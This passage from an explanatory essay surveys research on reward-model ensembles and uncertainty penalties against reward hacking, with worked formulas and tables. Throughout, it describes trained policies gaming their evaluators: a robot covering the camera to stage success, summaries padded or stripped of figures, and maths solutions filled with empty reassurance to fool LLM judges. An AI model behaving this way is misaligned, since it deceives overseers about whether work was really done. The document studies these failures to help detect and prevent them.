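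None of the models was trained on examples of an arm over the camera, so their scores for it are unreliable and vary widely. Training on the mean score would favour this trick over using the bin, but training on the minimum or with a variance penalty would favour the bin. Neither rule helps with rubbish behind the counter, because all five models make the same mistake about it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

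combined reward = −c × ln[average of exp(−score / c)].

The formula describes an imaginary opponent who shifts weight towards the lowest scores, subject to a KL penalty with coefficient c. If c is very large, the opponent can barely shift any weight and the result is close to the mean. As c approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. In between, it is roughly the mean minus variance/(2c), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2c).

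For the arm over the camera, c = 0.5 gives 0.61, close to the 0.62 in the table. At c = 0.05, the formula gives 0.37, but the corresponding variance penalty, with λ = 10, gives −0.14, lower than any of the five scores. A large λ can therefore penalize disagreement more than even the most pessimistic reading of the scores justifies. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting c equal to b, the strength of the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to choose λ separately. They didn't test this in training, and they note that with only five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

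### Early experiments

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned several copies of one language model to judge summaries, then checked whether the copies disagreed most where they were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was weak, at most 0.36. Using disagreement to decide which summaries people should compare next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

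Coste, Anwar and colleagues were more successful in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model, which labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers disagree roughly that often. They trained five reward models on the same labels with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

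With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, while the mean showed it only when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final policy considerably worse. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance of the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests the penalty worked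 as intended, by keeping the policy away from answers that only some of the models overrated.

However, like Gao and colleagues' experiments, this one leaves out systematic mistakes by human evaluators, which all five models would learn.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models on three tasks. The rewards for summarising Reddit posts and for answering as a helpful assistant were based on human preferences. The reward for summarising news articles measured whether the summary was consistent with the article. To test Gleave and Irving's suspicion, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes.

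The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. The disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning.

Ensembles were more useful when their models had different pretraining. On the Reddit task, the researchers used the largest reward models to choose among sampled summaries. An even larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single model made the choice, 87.3% with the mean of five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the mean of five with different pretraining. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered little, although taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

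The Bradley–Terry formula determines only differences in reward between answers to the same question, so one model in an ensemble might score every answer to a question three points higher than another. The minimum score would then always come from the lower-scoring model, and the variance would be large even if the two models ranked the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

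### Failures that every member shared

Even ensembles with different pretraining left some reward hacking in place. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes that appeared both in policies trained on the ensemble and in policies trained on its members:

- About half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
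- They also copied about twice as much text from the original post.
- News summaries became much shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers.

The news summaries are an example of neglect. A short summary without figures contains little that could contradict the article, so it gets a high reward for consistency even though it gives the reader less information than summaries did before training.

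The lists are harder to explain because they were about equally common in the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. The preferences therefore don't obviously explain why the models scored lists higher, which suggests that reward models can share a mistake their evaluators didn't make. Length and copying are more like salience biases. Preferred summaries were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.

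Eisenstein and colleagues think disagreement did not reveal these failures because ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline answers but can all extrapolate in the same way to answers far from their training data. A policy that moves far enough can reach answers that every member scores too highly.

The evaluator can also share these mistakes. The larger reward model that measured quality had been trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. When the researchers replaced it with a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, they found more reward hacking.

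### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much protection an ensemble loses when its members share errors. Suppose each of J models has the same error variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is r. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

[J s² + J(J − 1) r s²] / J² = **s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J)**.

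If the models are on a common scale, their average disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores, is

s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities add up to s², so disagreement can't reveal the error that remains after averaging. The table shows both quantities for five models, as shares of s², and the number of independent models that would be equally accurate.

| Correlation r | Error left in the mean | Visible as disagreement | Equivalent independent models |
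|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

At r = 0.8, even an unlimited number of models would leave 0.80 of the variance, so using more than five barely reduces it. The uncertainty penalty also gets weaker as the shared error grows, when a developer would want it to get stronger.

A salience bias pushes r towards 1 because it raises the score of every behaviour that has the conspicuous feature, in every model that learned from the same evaluators. If all five models score staged success at 0.70 and genuine success at 0.65, their disagreement is zero, so no penalty applies. Training on the ensemble then has the same result as training on one model.

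Correlated errors also matter more when a developer selects from more answers. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the errors don't have unusually heavy tails, the best of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean's error. With s² = 1 and K = 100, the limit for five models is 1.4 points if their errors are independent and 2.8 points if r = 0.8.

Real judges can have strongly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. About half of these mistakes came from choosing the label "contradiction" too often.

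Different teams developed the robot reward models that Luo and colleagues tested, but the models share the error of scoring failures involving the wrong drawer about as high as successes. On average, Robometer scored successes only 0.03 above these failures, while RoboReward-8B scored both the same, about 0.3 higher than Robometer did. Judging by these averages, taking the mean of the two models would leave a gap of less than 0.02 between success and failure, and taking the minimum would leave 0.03. A variance penalty would deduct nearly the same amount from both outcomes, because the two models' scores differ by about 0.3 on each.

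### What an outside measurement adds

Afrin and Shihab prove that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its members share. If you add some amount to the true quality of each behaviour and subtract the same amount from every model's error, the scores stay the same. For example, if five models score an attempt at 0.70, the attempt may be worth 0.70, or it may be worth 0.20 and each model may have overrated it by 0.50. The scores, including how much they vary, are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can distinguish them, however many models there are.

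An outside measurement of quality can reveal errors that all the models in an ensemble share. For example, a person could open the bin after a sample of attempts and compare the result with the ensemble's score. But if the measurement is noisy, its errors look exactly like shared errors. Suppose five models have independent errors with variance 1, and the outside measurement has an error variance of 0.5. The true error variance of the models' mean is 0.2, but a developer who treats the measurement as the truth will estimate 0.7 (0.2 + 0.5).

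Afrin and Shihab's solution uses two outside measurements. The developer subtracts each one from the ensemble's score, multiplies the two differences, and averages the product over many attempts. The noise cancels if the measurements' errors are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors. That assumption is most credible when the measurements work in different ways, such as a person who looks in the bin and a scale that weighs it.

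The method worked in simulations, but it is hard to apply in practice. Two reward models from different families, used as outside measurements, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they are unlikely both to be good measures of quality on the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error on maths problems with known answers. They had 80 pairs of answers and estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000.

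They also compared ways of combining five real judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths questions, and each method chose one answer per question. The mean chose a correct answer on 12 questions, the minimum and the variance penalty on 13 each, and the single judge that had looked best in advance on 9. The language model solved only 3% of problems in general, so these numbers are too small to rank the methods reliably. Averaged over all the judges, using five instead of one slightly improved quality and more strongly reduced how much the ensemble overrated its chosen answers. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat the mean.

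### When averaging works and when it fails

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging reward models can work. They assume that the models are independent draws from some training process, and that the average over all possible draws equals the true reward for every answer. Under these assumptions, the true reward of a policy trained on the mean of n models approaches the best possible value as n grows. The shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves the upper bound on it.

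The result depends on the second assumption, which a salience bias violates. If every model overrates staged success by about 0.5, the average of a thousand models does too. The reweighting rule then multiplies the odds of staged success by an extra factor of exp(0.5/b), which is about 12 at b = 0.2 and 148 at b = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover systematic bias.

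Evaluators with quite different origins can still share a bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems without giving it the answers. A language model was shown each solution and asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model judged its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%.

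When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions began to include empty reassurance, such as a claim that the answer was the only logical conclusion, and to repeat the final answer many times. This is staged success followed by overoptimisation, and both are easy to detect here because the correct answers are known.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral, which come from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model learned to use wording that most of the evaluators scored highly. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test using the lowest of the four rewards or adding a variance penalty, which might have helped if one evaluator had given the wording a low score.

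A small amount of outside information worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluator's prompts included the correct answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose empty reassurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on the 99% of problems where the evaluator lacks the answer. That adds about 0.09 to the average reward. If the solution is wrong and the evaluator has the answer, the probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.00001. Even if this happens on only 1% of problems, it lowers the average reward by about 0.12, which is more than the reassurance adds.

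Other tests in 2026 were more favourable to methods based on several models. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduced the reward where the models in an ensemble disagreed about an action's value or human annotators disagreed with each other. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small decision and control tasks, which are much simpler than judging a chat answer.

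Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one reward model. They copied parts of a network into eight "experts", trained them to specialise, then merged them into a single network of ordinary size. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions generally had higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using any of the three rules. The gold score still fell after its peak, though less than with an ordinary reward model. The gold model was trained on the same preferences, so the comparison can't show whether merging removes a bias in them.

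### Caution before later training

Besides using uncertainty penalties, researchers can keep the policy close to its starting point in an early stage of training, in the hope that it will exploit the reward less in a later one. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can backfire. They used direct preference optimisation to train versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preferences, with a weak, medium or strong KL penalty. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and measured its accuracy on maths problems.

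Their measure of cumulative reward hacking was 31.1 after the weak penalty, 43.0 after the medium one and 145.8 after the strong one. They propose that a strong penalty makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models.

This is weak evidence. Three results would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The versions with a stronger penalty in the first stage also had a stronger one in the second, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of early caution. The measure is also doubtful. It divides each reward by its starting value, and in one run the gap between proxy and true reward reached −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero. The gap was negative most of the time, but the measure counts only the positive parts.

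The paper's proof contradicts the proposed explanation, because it implies that a stronger penalty makes answers more varied. The measured variety doesn't support the explanation either, since it was almost identical in all three versions. The experiment is a reason not to assume that early caution protects later training, but it doesn't show that caution does harm.

### Unfamiliar behaviour

Uncertainty penalties work best when optimisation leads to behaviour that the reward models haven't seen and score differently from one another. Hahami and colleagues give an example in which eight of ten models give a suspect answer a high score and two give it a low one. The mean stays fairly high, but the answer is rejected under either the minimum score or a strong variance penalty. An arm over the kitchen camera is a similar case. Many of the stranger results of overoptimisation, such as policies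 that repeat rare tokens, may also be of this kind.

The penalty can also discourage good behaviour that is unfamiliar. If a robot discovers a faster way to collect rubbish, the models may disagree about it because it is new. A developer who can collect more human judgements could use the disagreement to choose which attempts people check, although Gleave and Irving's results suggest this may be no better than choosing at random.

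Some methods penalise unfamiliar answers directly, so they don't depend on reward models disagreeing. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far an answer's internal representation is from those of the starting policy's answers, giving more weight to distance in directions where the starting policy's answers hardly vary. This could catch a summary that every reward model overrates because it is so long.

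A distance penalty would be less useful against staged success that the starting policy already produces. The kitchen robot and Luo and colleagues' drawer robot both staged success in about one attempt in seven before training. These attempts look familiar, so the penalty is unlikely to lower their scores much. Training makes them more common but no less familiar. The same problem applies to the assistant's lists, since about 8% of the answers in the preference data already contained one.

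### Diversity that could catch a salience bias

Reward models with different seeds or pretraining generalise differently from their training comparisons. If those comparisons contain the evaluators' bias, the models need different training evidence or different inputs. For the kitchen robot, this could mean adding a model that reads a sensor in the bin.

Suppose this sixth model gives staged success a score of 0.05 and genuine success 0.65. The mean score for staged success falls from 0.70 to 0.59, below that of genuine success, and its minimum score falls to 0.05. Adding more models that see only the floor would not raise this minimum, but it would dilute the sensor's effect on the mean. With 13 floor-only models, staged success would again have the higher mean.

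The evidence could differ in other ways. One reward model for chat answers might be trained on judgments from people who had three minutes, and another on judgments from experts who had an hour and access to the sources. For a software agent, one judge could read the closing message while another inspected the database. The re-rendered reward that fixed the drawer problem uses different evidence from the original reward, so the two would score wrong-drawer failures differently. Rubric dropout also varies the reward, but it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

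Such an ensemble is only as good as the additional evidence, especially under the minimum, where one faulty member is enough to give good behaviour a low score. But the evidence doesn't have to be perfect. If the bin sensor missed one genuine success in ten and scored it 0.05, genuine success would still average 0.59 under the minimum, far more than the 0.05 for staged success. The minimum would give the same results if the sensor were combined with just one of the floor models instead of all five.
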